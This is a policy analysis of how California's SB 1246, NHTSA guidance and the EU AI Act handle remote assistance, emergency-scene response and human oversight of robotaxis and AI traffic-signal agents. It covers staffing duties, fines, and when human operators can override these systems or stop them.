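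In California, remote assistants must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its lane, a power they don't have under British terminology for remote operation. This is useful only if the assistant is watching the car, which she usually isn't until it sends a request for help.

A company may also restrict each type of request to assistants it has trained and certified for that type. This seems sensible after an assistant's wrong answer about a school bus. But if only half the team may answer questions about school buses, those questions will wait longer in a surge than the queueing formulas predict, since the formulas assume that anyone on duty can take the next request.

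Dispatchers fall outside both definitions. The DMV counts their work as "remote operations support", but its licence and training requirements cover only drivers and assistants. The requirements probably don't cover an employee who marks a region as blacked out either, because she neither drives a car nor responds to a car's request for help, even though her decision changes how hundreds of cars cross junctions.

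### How many people, and how soon

An early draft of SB 1246 required one remote worker for every three vehicles and a technician at the scene within 10 minutes of an incident. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the ratio did not account for how often vehicles request help, and that the time limit did not account for geography and traffic. The final law includes neither the one-to-three ratio nor the 10-minute limit.

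The objection to the ratio was sound. In the earlier example of a blackout that hits 1,000 vehicles, about 91 people would be busy if no vehicle had to wait, compared with about eight on an ordinary day. A ratio of one person for every three vehicles would keep 333 on duty, most of them idle even in the blackout. For a fleet of 3,000, the size of Waymo's in February, the ratio would require 1,000 people instead of about 70.

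The law requires companies to have enough staff to "immediately respond to all calls or incidents" for which someone requests support, unless a wider telecommunications failure outside their control cuts off the car. It sets no staffing ratio, but taken literally this duty is stricter than any ratio, because no team of practical size can guarantee that nobody ever waits. Companies must also reserve enough network capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions that their own planning identifies. In practice, how demanding these rules are will depend largely on how large a surge each company chooses to plan for.

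Outsiders will have trouble checking that choice. Companies must tell the DMV how they decide the number of assistants on duty, but the quarterly statistics that the DMV will publish cover technicians' response times, blocked roads, crashes and officials' requests. The statistics don't include how often cars send assistants routine questions, so companies can keep that figure secret, as seven did when Senator Markey asked for it.

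The DMV has also stopped collecting disengagement reports, which it considered uninformative about safety. Several published staffing estimates are based on those reports. The DMV now collects reports of "immobilizations", which include only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away. A car that moves off by itself after a long wait doesn't count. Of the 1,593 long stops that Waymo reported from the San Francisco blackout, at most 64 would qualify.

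SB 1246 also creates the job of local incident technician, someone who goes to the car and has the authority and ability to drive or tow it away. The company must dispatch one immediately if an incident leaves a car immobilised or blocking traffic, or if an official or a 911 centre asks for one. The DMV has until July 2028 to set reasonable arrival times.

This could be a heavy burden during a surge. If a car waiting for an answer counts as blocking traffic, technicians in the blackout would have set out for about 1,500 stops that were resolved without their help. Companies could reasonably ask the DMV for a short grace period, except when a car is blocking an emergency vehicle.

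In a fleetwide failure, the company must immediately tell the affected cities where its cars are and what state they are in. The law defines a fleetwide failure as one caused by shared software, communications, navigation or another shared operational system. A city power cut doesn't obviously qualify, but the backlog of questions that the San Francisco power cut caused probably would, since the whole fleet relied on the same team of assistants.

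### Who pays for a blocked ambulance

From 2028, a city or county can sue a company for up to $5,000 each time it breaks the rules on dispatching technicians or reporting fleetwide failures. The penalty rises to $10,000 per vehicle if a car interferes with emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. A court may consider circumstances beyond the company's control.

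The 30 minutes start with the request, which may come long after the car first gets in the way. A dispatcher stuck on hold, as some were in the blackout, may be unable to make the request. The company would then be breaking the 30-second rule, but SB 1246 sets no fine for that, so the DMV would have to act against the permit.

The sums are small for a large company. If all 42 incidents San Francisco identified during the blackout had qualified, with one vehicle in each, the maximum would have been $420,000. Police can also send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Philip Koopman, in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, doubts that a fine of several hundred dollars matters to a big company, though he sees some merit in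 the argument that counting violations could be enough. The DMV's power over permits is a much bigger threat. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can restrict a fleet immediately, and the restriction stays in force while the company waits for a hearing.

Cities and responders see these duties as a way to return work to the companies that created it. Damon Conklin, who lobbies for California's cities, notes that existing law didn't require companies to send anyone to a stalled car, which could leave the job to local emergency staff (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*). Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill, argued that responders "cannot be left waiting on hold" or trying to figure out how to move the car (Office of Senator Dave Cortese, *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Advances*). Developers didn't actively support the bill, but the amendments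 seem to have met some of their concerns, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

*Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that San Diego transport officials still want more say over how driverless cars operate. SB 1246 lets a city claim money after its ambulance has been late, but gives the city no new power to limit the fleet beforehand.

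### Federal pressure without a federal duty

On 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, who heads the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to developers about driverless cars that had entered active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and cones. NHTSA (2026) calls this behavior a "functional insufficiency" and says emergency scenes are not rare edge cases.

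California's rules mainly help a responder reach a person who can move the car. Morrison demands that the car recognise the scene and stay out of the way, so that nobody has to call. That is the better aim, because calling a robotaxi company takes a firefighter away from the fire. But the letter creates no new duty. In it, Morrison asks developers to prioritise the problem, announces meetings with them by the end of the month, and warns that the agency will use its existing enforcement powers.

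Legal 500 reports that the federal strategy of 3 September 2026, known as AV 5.0, previews a first step towards performance standards for automated driving. The strategy creates no binding duties. A bill in Congress, H.R. 10033, would require an emergency hotline and a federal rule within two years on how automated cars must support responders, but Congress is unlikely to act on it this session.

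### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) comes closest to a general rule on human control of learned traffic systems. It classes AI as high-risk if it is intended to be used as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. Robotaxis fall mainly under separate law on vehicle approval, so the Act's high-risk rules matter more for systems that control traffic signals and speed limits.

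Under the 2024 text, a signal agent is a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. But one of the act's explanatory recitals describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect people or property and aren't necessary for the infrastructure to work. A supplier could argue that an agent that chooses every green light falls outside this description because the junction can't work without it. The supplier could add that separate equipment prevents conflicting greens, so a bad agent causes queues rather than collisions. I find this argument plausible for signals but weak for agents like those on I-24, whose main purpose is to warn drivers about a queue.

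Article 14 requires systems that do qualify to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware that people tend to trust automation too much. They must also be able to disregard or override any output, and to stop the system in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

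This gives people the final say if they choose to use it, but it doesn't specify when they should. It also sets no response time and doesn't establish who judges whether a crash has made an agent unreliable. The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" is open to dispute too. A supplier could argue that the one-way cap on I-24 is proportionate, even though it leaves operators unable to correct a mistaken 30.

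A safe stop is harder to define for a junction than for a factory machine, because something else must control the signals when the agent stops. The replacement may perform much worse than the agent, as a fixed timing plan did in the mild incidents that Nguyen and colleagues simulated. The authority should therefore test the fallback as carefully as the agent.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but for systems on the high-risk list they were postponed that year to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then come under the act only if their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that installs an agent in early 2027 could therefore run it for more than three years, without significantly changing its design, before Article 14 applies.

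### When software must give way without an order

Two of California's rules require driverless cars to give way without being prompted. A company must certify that it has designed its software to detect and respond to active emergency vehicles. It must also certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the conditions it designed them for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The company has to describe what a car does when it leaves those conditions, such as handing over to a remote driver, coming to a safe stop, or driving on until it reaches a safe place.

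The second rule comes closest to a handover trigger in these laws, but it covers only limits the company has written down. A junction with dark signals may be well within the listed conditions and still leave the car unable to determine how to proceed. No rule sets how uncertain a car must be before it requests help, or how long it may wait in a traffic lane for an answer. The DMV defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition. After a system failure that endangers people, the car should move clear of traffic only "to the extent practicable", which is looser than the minimum standard Bryant Walker Smith proposed after the blackout.

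Signal agents have no equivalent trigger. Pre-emption responds to a request from an emergency vehicle, and Article 14 depends on a person deciding to step in. A road authority can write its own trigger, though none of these rules requires it to. For example, it could switch a junction to a tested backup plan when sensors show that traffic in the exit lane hasn't moved for three green phases.
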